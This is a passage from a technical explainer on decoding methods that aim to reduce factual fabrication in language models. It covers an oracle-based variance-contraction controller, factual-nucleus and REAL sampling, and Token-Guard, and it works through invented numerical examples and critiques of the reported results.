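| Stockholm | 0.30 | 0.05 | +1.79 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Uppsala | 0.15 | 0.45 | −1.10 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Lund | 0.05 | 0.10 | −0.69 | 0.03 | 0.00 |

The average gap is 0.5 × 0.22 + 0.3 × 1.79 − 0.15 × 1.10 − 0.05 × 0.69, or about 0.45. The average squared gap is 1.19, and subtracting 0.45² leaves a variance of 0.99. The oracle's top token is Uppsala, so the trigger value is 1.10. A dose of 0.5 requires a variance of about 0.50, which the controller reaches with $\lambda \approx 0.68$ and $\nu \approx 0.21$. These values give multipliers of 1.01 for Copenhagen, 0.42 for Stockholm, 0.15 for Uppsala and 0.35 for Lund. Multiplying the model's probabilities by these multipliers and rescaling gives the contraction column.

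Stockholm, which the model rates six times as high as the oracle does, falls from 30% to 19%. Uppsala also falls, from 15% to 3%, even though the oracle gives it 45%. The step doesn't copy the oracle, and Chakrabarti intended this. A controller that removed only the candidates the model overrates would also reduce the average gap and, in effect, leak the oracle's answer into the text. The experiment then couldn't separate the effect of variance from the effect of a better-informed model.

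### Finding the two multipliers

The controller finds $\lambda$ and $\nu$ with a nested search. For each value of $\lambda$ in the outer search, the inner search adjusts $\nu$ until the average gap under $q$ equals $\mu$. The controller then compares the resulting variance with the target. If the variance is too high, it increases $\lambda$ and repeats the inner search. In the example, setting $\lambda = 0.68$ alone would lower the average gap from 0.45 to 0.35. Raising $\nu$ to 0.21 restores the average to 0.45, mainly by bringing Stockholm's probability back up from 14% to 19%.

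Each search has at most one solution. For a fixed $\lambda$, the average gap rises with $\nu$ at a rate equal to the variance of the gap under $q$, which is positive unless only one gap value remains. With the average held fixed, a larger $\lambda$ lowers the variance if at least three different gaps are available. The controller can therefore find each solution by starting with one value that is too low and one that is too high, then narrowing the interval with Brent's method, a standard root-finding procedure.

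Chakrabarti set a tolerance of $10^{-10}$ and a limit of 200 iterations. The median drift reported is at most $10^{-11}$ nats, but a few positions could drift by up to 0.01 nats because the controller skips the correction if the average gap is already that close to $\mu$. Even a drift of 0.01 nats is small compared with average gaps of several tenths of a nat.

The controller cannot achieve every dose. If only two candidates with different gaps remain, the average gap determines both probabilities, so no contraction is possible. With more candidates, the variance is lowest when all the probability is on the two whose gaps lie just below and just above the average. In the example, these are Copenhagen and Stockholm, which give a variance of 0.30, so the dose cannot go below 0.31.

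This limit can matter because the controller searches only the model's nucleus, the candidates that nucleus sampling would keep. The nucleus may contain very few candidates when the model is confident. At such positions, the controller stops at the end of its search range and records the variance it reached. For target doses of 0.5 to 0.75, the recorded fractions were 0.50 to 0.77 across the six models, so the controller mostly met its targets.

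The sampling program then draws a token from $q$ instead of $p_M$. Chakrabarti used the same random numbers for the controlled and uncontrolled versions of a response, so any difference between them comes from the intervention. Suppose the program lists the cities in the order of the table and draws the random number 0.60. Under the model's distribution, that number falls in Stockholm's interval, from 0.50 to 0.80. After the contraction, Copenhagen's interval runs from 0 to 0.75, so the same number selects Copenhagen. The model then continues the text from Copenhagen instead of Stockholm, and after the window closes it writes normally until the next trigger.

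### Why "fixed KL" does not mean equally close to the oracle

Chakrabarti calls the method "a pure variance knob at fixed KL". Before the contraction, the average gap is indeed the KL divergence between the model and the oracle. But $\delta$ still compares the oracle with the old distribution $p_M$, while the sampling program now draws from $q$. A short derivation, which is not Chakrabarti's, gives the divergence of the new distribution. Writing $q/p_O$ as $(q/p_M)\times(p_M/p_O)$ inside the logarithm splits the sum in two:

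$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_O) = \sum_x q(x)\log\frac{q(x)}{p_M(x)} + \sum_x q(x)\log\frac{p_M(x)}{p_O(x)} = \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_M) + \mathbb{E}_q[\delta].$$

The controller holds $\mathbb{E}_q[\delta]$ at $\mu$, which equals $\mathrm{KL}(p_M\|p_O)$. Therefore

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_O) = \mathrm{KL}(p_M\,\|\,p_O) + \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_M).$$

The last term is positive whenever $q$ differs from $p_M$. Every contraction therefore moves the distribution further from the oracle by exactly the amount it moves away from the model. In the example, the divergence rises from 0.45 to 0.60. The average of the old gap stays fixed, so "fixed mean gap" would be a more accurate name.

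The dose is the variance of the old gap, weighted by the new probabilities, as a fraction of the original variance. If decoding risk means the variance of the gap between the distribution in use and the oracle, the controller should instead compute the risk from $\log q - \log p_O$. In the example that variance is 0.55, so 55% of the risk remains at a nominal dose of 50%.

The rise in divergence is the smallest that the constraints allow. Take any other distribution $r$ whose gap has the same average and variance as under $q$. Because $\log(q/p_M)$ depends on the candidate only through $\delta$ and $\delta^2$, its average is the same under $r$ as under $q$, and it follows that

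$$\mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,p_M) = \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_M) + \mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,q).$$

No other distribution with the same average gap and variance is closer to the model or, by the previous identity, to the oracle. The formula is therefore a sensible way to isolate variance, provided the result isn't mistaken for a distribution that agrees better with the oracle.

Setting $\lambda = 0$ shows what the $\nu$ term does by itself. Since $e^{\nu\delta}$ equals $(p_M/p_O)^\nu$, the formula becomes

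$$q(x) \propto p_M(x)^{1+\nu}\,p_O(x)^{-\nu},$$

a geometric mix of the model and the oracle. At $\nu = 0$ it gives the model, at $\nu = -1$ the oracle, and at $\nu = -0.5$ an equal mix. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, used the same kind of mix to combine a model before and after preference training. They showed that a program can compute it as a weighted sum of the two models' logits. They also tried weights above 1, which extrapolate beyond the trained model and away from the original, and at a weight of 10 the text began to lose coherence.

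In the city example, $\nu$ is +0.21, so this part of the formula pushes away from the oracle. An equal mix would cut the divergence from 0.45 to about 0.10 and raise Uppsala from 15% to 29%. That mix would be the natural choice if the only goal were text closer to the oracle's, but it changes the average gap, which Chakrabarti wanted to hold constant.

### Which candidates lose probability

Uppsala loses probability because, at any achievable dose below 1, the formula lowers the probability of the candidates with the lowest and highest gaps. The logarithm of $q/p_M$ is a downward-opening parabola in the gap, so the candidates that gain probability all have gaps within one interval. If the lowest-gap candidate were among them, probability would move from higher gaps to lower ones, and the average gap would fall. The controller keeps the average fixed, so this candidate must lose probability.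 The same argument applies to the highest-gap candidate, except that the average would rise.

The lowest-gap candidate is the token the model underrates most, which in the city example is the oracle's top token. The trigger selects positions where the model gives that token unusually little probability relative to the oracle, so at $K = 0$ the contraction will often lower its probability further. The sentence about Tveitnes's childhood is a bad case of this, where a dose of 0.5 requires $\lambda \approx 1.01$ and $\nu \approx -1.48$.

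| Town | Model | Oracle | Gap | Contraction | Temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bergen | 0.40 | 0.10 | +1.39 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Oslo | 0.30 | 0.10 | +1.10 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Trondheim | 0.15 | 0.70 | −1.54 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Stavanger | 0.10 | 0.05 | +0.69 | 0.23 | 0.04 |
| Paris | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.01 |

The probability of Trondheim, the right answer, falls from 15% to 5%, so the chance of naming a wrong town rises from 85% to 95%. Bergen, the model's most probable error, also becomes less likely, but most of the lost probability goes to Stavanger and Paris, which are also wrong. Both gain because their gaps lie near the centre of the bell curve. The divergence from the oracle rises from 0.72 to 0.99.

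This example is invented and unfavourable to the method. If Copenhagen were the right answer in the other example, contraction would raise the chance of a correct city from 50% to 75%. Contraction helps when the correct token's gap is close to the average, and does harm when only the oracle ranks the correct token highly. We can't tell from the algebra which case is more common in real text. In verified responses, Chakrabarti reports that the fabrication rate in the later part of the response fell by 35 to 74% with the best setting for each model.

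### How contraction differs from a lower temperature

In the city example, lowering the temperature to 0.4 is much simpler than variance contraction and gives almost the same result. It leaves the variance at 0.51, and moving just 2.4% of the probability would turn one distribution into the other.

| Quantity | Model | Contraction | Temperature 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gap | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
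| Variance of gap | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Divergence from oracle | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Entropy | 1.14 | 0.74 | 0.68 |

The temperature change lets the average gap drift up by 0.05, which Chakrabarti designed the contraction to prevent. But a reader would hardly notice the difference between the contraction and the temperature change. A temperature change needs only the model's own probabilities, so if the two operations usually give similar results, the oracle contributes little beyond choosing the positions.

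According to Mattei and Loureiro (2026) in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, applying temperature scaling to a distribution with a single most probable option gives the closest distribution, measured by KL divergence, that has a given entropy. Contraction also makes the smallest change that meets a target, but its target is a given mean and variance of the gap. Mattei and Loureiro also emphasise that temperature scaling never changes the ranking of the options.

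Contraction can change the ranking of candidates. In the childhood example, it makes Oslo the most probable town instead of Bergen. It also raises the entropy from 1.39 to 1.50 nats, which flattens the distribution, whereas a lower temperature would sharpen it. A temperature of 0.5 also raises the average gap from 0.72 to 1.03. The two operations change the distribution in the same direction when the model's leading candidate has a gap near the average, but can change it in opposite directions otherwise.

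By the formula, a gap that is the same for every candidate leaves the distribution unchanged, because the exponential factor is then also the same for every candidate and cancels when the controller rescales. This contradicts Chakrabarti's claim that contraction reduces to temperature sharpening in this case. The connection to temperature comes from the $\nu$ term. If the oracle gave every candidate the same probability, that term alone would raise the model's probabilities to the power $1+\nu$, which is temperature scaling.

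The two may often agree in real text. In the Qwen3 models, the excess kurtosis of the gaps on the tokens of 58 biographies rose from 8.9 to 33.0 with model size. Excess kurtosis is zero for a normal distribution, and high values mean that most gaps are small while a few are extreme. If the candidates at a single position follow the same pattern, most of the variance will come from a few improbable tokens, and removing them will sharpen the distribution much as a lower temperature would. However, the trigger selects unusual positions, where at least one token with a high probability under the oracle has a strongly negative gap.

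Chakrabarti swept offsets and doses and compared each combination with an uncontrolled response, but did not vary the temperature. Any improvement could therefore come from reducing the variance of the gap specifically, or from making any safe, sharper choice at positions where the two models disagree. A direct test would lower the temperature in the same two-token windows, with the same triggers, until the variance fell by the same fraction.

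Experiments that change the temperature of the whole response do not fill this gap. *HalluHard* (2026), a multi-turn benchmark of legal, medical, research and coding questions, found that temperature had a negligible effect on fabrication. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) compared temperatures of 0 and 1 in four open-weight models on 1,094 questions about obscure knowledge. The share of complete answers changed by at most 0.46 percentage points, and the difference was not significant for any model.

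In *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness* (2025), however, accuracy fell in every model as temperature rose, sometimes by over 60% in small models. That study used only questions the models had already answered correctly, so random sampling could introduce far more errors than it could remove. The findings are compatible, because sharpening helps only where the model already ranks the right answer first, which is less common on hard questions.

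Troshin, Mohammed and colleagues (2025) came closer to the missing test in *Control the Temperature*, with a controller that sharpens the token distribution only at risky positions. They defined the sampling risk at a position as the accuracy lost by sampling that token and choosing all the others greedily. To label positions, they took correct greedy solutions to maths problems, forced each of several likely next tokens, completed the solution greedily and checked the answer. They then trained a linear classifier to predict the risk from Llama-3.1-8B's activations, and switched to greedy decoding wherever it predicted high risk.

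This gave a better balance of accuracy and variety than sampling methods that only cut off improbable tokens, though the advantage was small at temperatures of 0.5 and below. The classifier needs no oracle while the model writes. However, Troshin and colleagues tested mathematical reasoning and multiple-choice questions, where final answers are easy to check automatically. Labelling factual writing the same way would require a verifier to examine every alternative completion.

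Even an exact match at one position might not carry over to the whole response. Mattei and Loureiro constructed a model that writes two tokens. After the slightly more probable first token, two options for the second are nearly equally likely; after the other first token, the second is almost certain. Lowering the temperature makes the more probable first token more common and, over part of the temperature range, increases the entropy of the two-token sequence. Changing any token in a biography likewise changes which claims the model makes next.

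### Why the oracle must run while the model writes

Both stages of the controller use the oracle. The trigger requires the oracle's top token at every position, including the large majority where the controller does not intervene. The contraction then requires the oracle's probability for every candidate in the nucleus, because $\delta$, $\mu$, $\lambda$ and $\nu$ all depend on it. The controller cannot obtain these values in advance because they depend on the text so far, which the intervention changes.

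Chakrabarti describes the computation needed to find $\lambda$ and $\nu$ as negligible compared with running the two models. This is plausible, because the search only repeats simple arithmetic over the nucleus at a minority of positions. The second model adds much more time and memory. Liu and colleagues found that combining the logits of two models of equal size doubles both, and an oracle is usually the larger model. Qwen3-4B with its 32B oracle has nine times as many parameters to store and run as Qwen3-4B alone, and the 14B model with the same oracle has 3.3 times as many as it has alone.

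Anyone with enough compute for this could have the oracle write the response instead. On LongFact++, responses by Qwen3-32B were 75.2% supported on average, compared with 59.3% for the 4B model, 65.0% for the 8B and 68.7% for the 14B. The controller is therefore more useful as an experiment on what causes fabrications than as a product. Chakrabarti presents it as a ceiling on what controllers can achieve by reducing variance, not as a usable decoding rule. The ceiling doesn't apply to controllers that also change the average gap, such as one that mixes in some of the oracle's distribution.

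Other work uses a larger model more sparingly. *R2R* (2025) has a small model write most of the text and a large one write selected tokens. Its router, a six-layer network, predicts whether the large model's reasoning would diverge, based on the small model's last-layer activations, its 100 highest logits and the token it has just chosen. Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *TokenRouter* that this method matches the quality of a 32B model while using that model for only 5% of the tokens and a 1.5B model for the rest. That result concerns answer quality, not fabrication in factual writing, but it suggests that a small model's internal state can predict many of its disagreements with a larger one.

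A router like this could replace the trigger and eliminate most of the oracle's separate steps. The contraction would still need the oracle's probabilities at every position in a window, and the oracle would have to process the text written since its last turn, though it can do so in one pass. Frequent switching also slows ordinary serving software, which makes every request in a batch wait for the slowest model. Fu and colleagues built a system that runs each model at its own pace and measured 2 to 64 times the throughput of existing implementations.

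Another option is to move the second model's contribution into training. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) trains one model to reproduce the geometric mix of two, so only one model has to run during generation. This is harder to do for variance contraction, because the trained model would have to learn both where the trigger would fire and what the contraction would do there.

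## REAL sampling: narrowing the token choice when uncertainty is too high

REAL sampling needs only a helper about a hundredth the size of the model it controls, whereas variance contraction needs an oracle that is usually much larger than the model. The helper forecasts how uncertain the model will be about the next token and how uncertain an ideal model would be. The larger the difference, the fewer tokens the controller lets the sampling program draw from.

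### The forerunner: a fixed schedule

Lee, Ping and colleagues (2022), in *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation*, narrowed the choice of tokens according to their position in the sentence. They reasoned that randomness does little harm at the start of a sentence, when almost any continuation could still be true, and more harm later. "Samuel Witwer's father is" cannot be false yet, but "a Lutheran minister" can. Their method, factual-nucleus sampling, sets the nucleus threshold for the $t$-th token of a sentence to

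$$p_t = \max\{\omega,\; p\,\lambda^{t-1}\},$$

where $p$ is the starting threshold, $\lambda$ is the rate of decay and $\omega$ is a lower limit. The threshold returns to $p$ after each full stop.

With $p = 0.9$, $\lambda = 0.9$ and $\omega = 0.3$, the threshold reaches its lower limit at the twelfth token. If each word is one token, "Bergen" is the eighth token in the sentence about Tveitnes, where the threshold is 0.43 and only Bergen and Oslo remain as candidates. But if a sentence began "In 1912", the threshold for the year would be 0.81, even though a model can get a date wrong as easily at the start of a sentence as at the end of one.

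Lee and colleagues also built FactualityPrompts, a benchmark in which models continue 8,000 true and 8,000 false sentences. It measures the share of named entities (such as people, places and dates) that do not appear in the relevant Wikipedia article, and the share of continuations that a language-inference program classifies as following from a Wikipedia sentence. On 200 continuations, the two measures correlated at −0.77 and 0.81 with one researcher's judgement, but only at −0.46 and 0.47 with a majority vote that included two crowd workers.

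The table gives results for a 1.3B model continuing true sentences. Diversity is the number of distinct four-word sequences relative to the length of the text, and repetition is how often the text ends in a loop.

| Decoding | Unsupported entities | Supported continuations | Diversity | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 39.9% | 12.9% | 0.05 | 33.1% |
| Nucleus, p = 0.9 | 52.4% | 2.9% | 0.88 | 0.2% |
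| Factual-nucleus | 42.1% | 10.1% | 0.55 | 7.1% |

The schedule achieved most of the factual benefit of greedy decoding with much less repetition. It also produced fewer unsupported entities than ordinary nucleus sampling at the same level of diversity.

Even greedy decoding left many errors. In the largest model (530B parameters), 20.9% of entities were unsupported with greedy decoding, compared with 33.3% with nucleus sampling. Random sampling therefore accounts for only a little over a third of the errors, though this estimate is rough because greedy text is so repetitive. In one greedy continuation, the model named Gayle Forman as the author of a Nicholas Sparks novel, an error that narrowing the choice of tokens further could not have prevented.

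### Separating openness from ignorance

Entropy can be high because the model doesn't know a fact or because many continuations are equally good. A controller that narrowed the choice wherever entropy is high, instead of following a schedule, would treat both cases the same way. Suppose the model assigns the same five probabilities to five towns after "grew up in" and to "She", "Her", "In", "After" and "Tveitnes" at the start of the next sentence. The entropy is 1.39 nats in both places. A better model would be more certain about the town, but it would still have several good ways to begin the sentence.

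Chang, Peng and colleagues used this difference to build a controller in *REAL Sampling* (2024; journal version 2025). They estimate the asymptotic entropy, the entropy an infinitely large model would have at the same position. They then subtract this estimate from the actual model's entropy and treat the excess, called residual entropy, as the risk of a fabrication.

To learn how entropy changes with size, Chang and colleagues ran seven models from the open Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on text from Wikipedia and the web. The smallest model had higher entropy than the largest at 90.2% of positions. For each context $c$, they described the decline with the curve

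$$e_c(s) = z_c + b_c\left(\frac{a_{c,0.5}}{x^{0.5}} + \sum_{k=1}^{10}\frac{a_{c,k}}{x^k}\right), \qquad x = \max\big(1,\; q_c(s-g_c)\big),$$

where $s$ is the logarithm of the number of parameters. None of the coefficients can be negative, so the curve never rises with size. As $s$ grows, the fractions shrink towards zero and leave $z_c$, the estimated asymptotic entropy.

The curve has 15 parameters but only seven measurements at each position, and running all seven models during generation would be slow. Chang and colleagues therefore trained a 70M model to predict the parameters from the preceding text. Similar contexts lead this small model to similar predictions, which averages out some of the noise in the measurements. During generation, it reads the last 40 tokens and the controller sets the nucleus threshold to

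$$p_c = \exp\!\left(-\frac{e_c(s_N) - z_c}{T}\right),$$

where $s_N$ is the size of the model that writes the text. The setting $T$ controls the strength, and a smaller $T$ narrows the choice more. It is separate from the sampling temperature. With no excess entropy, the threshold is 1 and every token remains available.

In the example, suppose the helper correctly predicts the model's entropy of 1.39 nats in both places, but estimates an asymptotic entropy of 0.19 for the town and 1.19 for the start of the sentence.

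| Position | Excess entropy | Threshold, T = 1 | Tokens kept | Threshold, T = 2 | Tokens kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town | 1.20 | 0.30 | 1 | 0.55 | 2 |
| Start of sentence | 0.20 | 0.82 | 3 | 0.90 | 4 |

A fixed threshold of 0.8 would keep three tokens in both places. Using the full entropy in the formula instead of the excess would give a threshold of 0.50 at $T = 2$ and keep two tokens in both. REAL sampling leaves more choice at the start of the sentence than at the town's name. Unlike variance contraction, it removes the lowest-ranked tokens without changing the relative probabilities of those that remain.

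### How far the estimate can be trusted

Chang and colleagues prove an upper bound on the threshold, assuming that the correct tokens all rank above the wrong ones, that the model gives them the right relative probabilities, and that the estimate of the excess is exact. If the correct tokens have a total probability of $g$, the threshold is at most $g^{1/T}$. At $T = 1$, this removes every wrong token. At $T = 2$, the limit is $\sqrt{g}$, which is 0.77 when $g = 0.6$, so wrong tokens may remain. Their human evaluation used $T = 2$, or 1.5 in combination with another method, and the proof does not guarantee that every wrong token is removed at either setting.

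The Tveitnes example breaks the first assumption because Trondheim, the right answer, ranks third, so the controller removes it at both settings of $T$.

Nobody can directly check the predicted entropy of an infinitely large model, but for the 6.9B model, the helper's predictions had a correlation of 0.84 with the measured entropies and an average error of 0.64 nats. A good fit to existing models doesn't guarantee a good extrapolation. A simpler curve, with the sum stopping at $k = 1$, fitted the 6.9B model equally well, yet Chang and colleagues found that it gave clearly worse results when used to control generation. An infinitely large model could also be confidently wrong if its training data were wrong or incomplete.

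The controller uses the helper's predictions of both entropies, based on the preceding words, rather than the current entropy of the model writing the text. The helper therefore forecasts how difficult a position usually is for a model of that size. Chang and colleagues found that using only the helper's prediction of the model's entropy, without the asymptotic entropy, gave much better results than using the measured entropy. Adding the asymptotic entropy back improved the results again. Much of the benefit may therefore come from recognising places where a name or another specific detail is due. Larger helpers, with 410M and 1B parameters, performed about as well as the 70M one.

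### Tests on FactualityPrompts

Chang and colleagues tested the controller mainly on Pythia 6.9B and compared it with 13 other sampling methods. Nine of these restrict token choice, including nucleus sampling, factual-nucleus sampling and several methods that use entropy. The other four change token probabilities, for example by lowering the temperature. At every level of diversity, REAL sampling produced more factual text than the nine methods that restrict token choice.

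REAL sampling can also be combined with contrastive decoding, which scores each candidate token by its logit in a large model minus its logit in a small one. The small model serves as a weaker reference, not an oracle. The combination was more factual than greedy decoding and more diverse than nucleus sampling at $p = 0.5$.

The preprint gives figures for four settings with roughly similar diversity, measured as the share of distinct two-word sequences. The human scores run from 1 to 5 and come from a smaller set of 100 prompts.

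| Decoding | Diversity | Unsupported entities | Supported sentences | Human score for factuality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nucleus, p = 0.6 | 27.5% | 40.2% | 7.9% | 2.15 |
| REAL, T = 2 | 26.6% | 38.9% | 9.4% | 2.32 |
| Contrastive decoding | 28.5% | 40.0% | 9.4% | 2.47 |
| REAL with contrastive decoding, T = 1.5 | 25.5% | 38.5% | 11.4% | 2.48 |

REAL sampling reduced unsupported entities by 1.3 percentage points compared with nucleus sampling. Both settings with REAL sampling produced less diverse text than their counterparts without it, which may explain part of the gains in this table. The comparison across all levels of diversity is therefore stronger evidence.

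The human evaluation doesn't clearly confirm that REAL sampling alone improves factuality. Workers rated its continuations more factual than those from nucleus sampling in 26% of comparisons and less factual in 20.5%, which was not a statistically significant difference. Its advantage in overall quality, 29.5% against 17%, was significant. Adding REAL sampling to contrastive decoding made almost no difference to factuality, winning 23.5% of comparisons and losing 23%. Only the combination was significantly more factual than nucleus sampling, at 35.5% against 21.5%. With 100 prompts and two workers per prompt, the test could easily have missed a small effect. The workers' factuality scores also correlated with each other at only 0.37.

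Generation took only about 11% longer with REAL sampling, even though Chang and colleagues had not optimised their program for speed. The helper doesn't need retraining for every model. The one trained on Pythia also improved factuality in OPT-6.7B and OpenLLaMA2-7B, particularly in OPT when combined with contrastive decoding.

All three models date from 2022 or 2023, and none has more than 7B parameters. The benefit may be smaller in newer models. Random sampling seems to cause few of their errors on some kinds of question, since *Blind Men and the Elephant* found almost no difference between temperatures of 0 and 1. The main test scored only the first sentence of each continuation. Scoring three sentences gave similar results, but even three sentences are much shorter than the biographies in Chakrabarti's experiment.

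### Newer evidence that local spikes matter

*TRACE* (September 2026) measured how much local spikes in uncertainty add to the average in newer models. Suppose nine tokens in a ten-token answer each have an entropy of 0.05 nats and the tenth, a town's name, has 1.39. The average is 0.18, the same as if every token had 0.18.

The method scores a finished answer by combining entropy weighted towards the early tokens, the highest entropy in any four-token window, and the total surprisal adjusted for length. The main tests used Qwen2.5-7B on questions in several languages, arithmetic problems, trivia and questions that invite common misconceptions. To isolate the effect of spikes in risk, the researchers grouped answers by average risk, then by how far the riskiest part rose above that average.

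| Average risk | Wrong answers, small spike | Wrong answers, large spike |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 22.4% | 55.4% |
| Medium | 59.1% | 84.3% |
| High | 85.0% | 90.4% |

Each group had 312 or 313 answers. The groups in the low-risk row are not perfectly matched, because the average risk was 0.090 in the answers with large spikes and 0.064 in the others. But adding spike size to the average also raised the AUROC from 0.774 to 0.808, so spikes provide information beyond the average.

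However, the method's best results depend more on answer length than on spikes. A version trained on labelled answers reached an AUROC of 0.792 over the four tasks. Removing answer length from its inputs lowered this to 0.757, while removing the local entropy measures lowered it only to 0.786. The researchers did not test whether narrowing the token choice at a spike would have prevented the error.

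### Confident fabrications

Entropy can't reveal an error when the model is confidently wrong. In *TRACE*, more than a fifth of the answers with low average risk and small spikes were wrong. The trained version detected arithmetic errors with an AUROC of 0.927 and wrong names or phrases with 0.836, but unsupported factual claims with only 0.607, not far above chance. *TRACE* presents its method as a complement to retrieval, repeated sampling and external verification, which can catch factual errors that cause little uncertainty during generation.

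A controller that follows the model's measured entropy also has a timing problem. Entropy falls back within about a token of the onset, so the controller would widen the token choice again just as the model began to elaborate on the wrong town.

REAL sampling avoids part of this problem because its helper can forecast a high risk where a town's name comes next, even when the model's own uncertainty is low. But lowering the threshold never removes the top-ranked token, so it cannot prevent a confident error.

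## Token-Guard and LettucePrevent: checking tokens before they are kept

Token-Guard and LettucePrevent check candidate tokens before the sampling program keeps one, so they can block even the model's top-ranked token. Token-Guard judges candidates mainly by the model's own activations and probabilities, while LettucePrevent compares each candidate with a source document.

### Token-Guard's check in hidden space

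Zhu, Rong and Luo (2026), in *Token-Guard*, presented their method at the International Conference on Learning Representations. At each step, the controller takes several candidate tokens, runs each one through the model and records the activations in the second-to-last layer. This list of numbers is the token's hidden state, $h$. The controller then scores each candidate $a$ with

$$F(a) = \lambda\,\cos(h_a, \bar{h}) + (1-\lambda)\,P(a),$$

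where $\bar{h}$ is the average hidden state of the tokens accepted so far and $P(a)$ is the model's probability for the candidate. The cosine is 1 when two hidden states point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. For the first token, the controller compares the candidate with the average over the prompt. Zhu and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.6 and rejected candidates that scored below 0.4. They call $F$ a hallucination score, although a high value marks a token as safe.

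Suppose that after "grew up in", both Bergen and Trondheim have a cosine of 0.80, since either town fits the text. Bergen scores 0.6 × 0.80 + 0.4 × 0.40 = 0.64 and Trondheim scores 0.54. Both pass, and the wrong town scores higher because the model gives it a higher probability. Any candidate with a cosine of at least 0.67 passes, however improbable it is, and a candidate with a probability of 0.96 needs a cosine of only 0.03. The check can therefore remove tokens that don't fit the text, but it will rarely stop a fluent fabrication that the model rates as highly probable.

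The paper's proof that this step reduces fabrication gives little reason to believe that it does. The proof assumes that $F$ measures how likely a token is to be false and that the controller makes tokens with a high $F$ less likely, but the actual controller keeps those tokens. Making high-scoring tokens less likely lowers the average of any score, so the proof would hold even for a score unrelated to facts.

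### Repairing segments and assembling an answer

Consecutive accepted tokens form a segment. The controller averages their hidden states, giving slightly more weight to tokens with higher scores, and computes

$$F_{\text{seg}} = 0.5\,F_{\text{token}} + 0.3\,\text{Consistency} + 0.2\,\text{Alignment}.$$

$F_{\text{token}}$ is the weighted average of the token scores. Consistency is 1 minus the average distance between the hidden states of neighbouring tokens, and alignment is the cosine between the segment's average hidden state and that of the prompt. The controller accepts a segment that scores at least 0.75, discards one below 0.55 and tries to repair anything in between. For example, a segment with values of 0.64, 0.80 and 0.70 for these three terms scores 0.70, so the controller tries to repair it.

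To repair a segment, the controller finds the lowest-scoring token and has the model rewrite it together with the token on each side. It repeats this up to three times and discards the segment if the score stays below 0.75. Repairs don't change later segments, so if a repair changed Bergen to Trondheim, a later segment about Bergen's harbour could remain. Rollback, which some controllers use against harmful text, would delete that segment too.

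The averaging can also hide the kind of local spike in risk that *TRACE* measured. If nine tokens score 0.80 and one scores 0.40, the weighted average is 0.77.

In the last stage, the controller groups the segments by their wording and builds an answer from the most typical segment of each group. It usually forms five groups and doesn't have to keep the segments in their original order. It computes a factual score, based on the segment scores and their agreement with a knowledge source, and a logical score, based on the similarity of neighbouring segments. The two combine into

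$$F_{\text{global}} = \frac{F_{\text{fact}}\,F_{\text{logic}}}{F_{\text{fact}} + F_{\text{logic}} - F_{\text{fact}}\,F_{\text{logic}}}.$$

An answer needs a global score of at least 0.7, which requires about 0.82 on each of the two parts if their scores are equal. If the global score is lower, the controller adjusts a segment threshold by 0.1 and revises the answer. After two unsuccessful rounds, it returns "cannot answer".

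The printed formula for $F_{\text{fact}}$ cannot be the one that produced the results. It takes a weighted average of the segment scores and then divides by the number of segments, so an answer with five segments could score at most 0.2 and would always fail.

### What Token-Guard gained and what it cost

Zhu and colleagues tested the method on seven sets of questions, in which each question comes with a passage containing the answer. The passages include financial reports, accounts of American football games, historical texts and biomedical papers. The main measure, F1, is the word overlap between the model's answer and a reference answer, on a scale from 0 to 100.

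The Token-Guard paper compares its method with four others. Chain-of-thought has the model write out its reasoning, and tree-of-thought explores several lines of reasoning. Guided decoding uses the model's evaluations of its own steps to steer a search, and predictive decoding looks ahead before choosing. The times and token counts are averages for Llama-3.1-8B on four of the question sets.

| Decoding | F1, Llama-3.1-8B | F1, Qwen3-8B | Seconds per answer | Tokens per answer |
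|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 28.3 | 44.3 | not given | not given |
| Chain-of-thought | 34.6 | 45.1 | 9.7 | 777 |
| Tree-of-thought | 33.3 | 45.1 | 54.3 | 3,537 |
| Predictive | 24.4 | 23.7 | 95.5 | 8,226 |
| Guided | 34.7 | 45.8 | 119.4 | 15,295 |
| Token-Guard | 51.0 | 54.0 | 113.3 | 12,113 |

The paper reports a gain of up to 16.3% over the best of these methods. That figure is the difference in points for Llama-3.1-8B, where the relative gain is 47%. For Qwen3-8B, the gain is 8.2 points. In a separate comparison, Self-RAG, which retrieves evidence and critiques its own text, averaged 51.8, slightly more than Token-Guard. Token-Guard did better on four of the seven sets.

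Token-Guard took about 12 times as long as chain-of-thought and generated 16 times as many tokens. Its time per answer ranged from 32 seconds on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical research questions, to 301 seconds on questions about COVID-19 papers. On average, it used slightly less compute than guided decoding.

Zhu and colleagues removed the system's parts one at a time on two of the question sets to find out which mattered. The full system averaged 56.2.

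| Part removed | F1 | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Token check | 37.3 | 18.9 |
| Prompt | 43.9 | 12.4 |
| Segment scoring | 49.7 | 6.6 |
| Global iteration | 52.1 | 4.2 |

The prompt tells the model to rely on the passage and to answer in a set format, which can raise word overlap without making the answer more accurate. Guided decoding averaged 39.1 on the same two sets, so Token-Guard led it by 17 points with the prompt but only 5 without it. If the other methods ran without comparable instructions, the prompt could explain much of Token-Guard's advantage.

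F1 is also a poor substitute for a fabrication rate. One question asked for a genus of moth, and Token-Guard correctly answered "Indogrammodes", but this counted as a failure because the reference answer was "Crambidae", the family. A response of "cannot answer" will also usually score as badly as an invented answer.

Some failures came from the check itself. When asked for the least common religion in Greater Manchester, Token-Guard chose Buddhism (0.2% of residents), although the passage listed Sikhism at 0.1%. Both words fit the passage equally well, so comparing hidden states does little to separate them. The method also worked badly with a 3B Llama model on RAGTruth, a benchmark with long passages, scoring 15.7 compared with 32.7 for chain-of-thought.

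### LettucePrevent's veto

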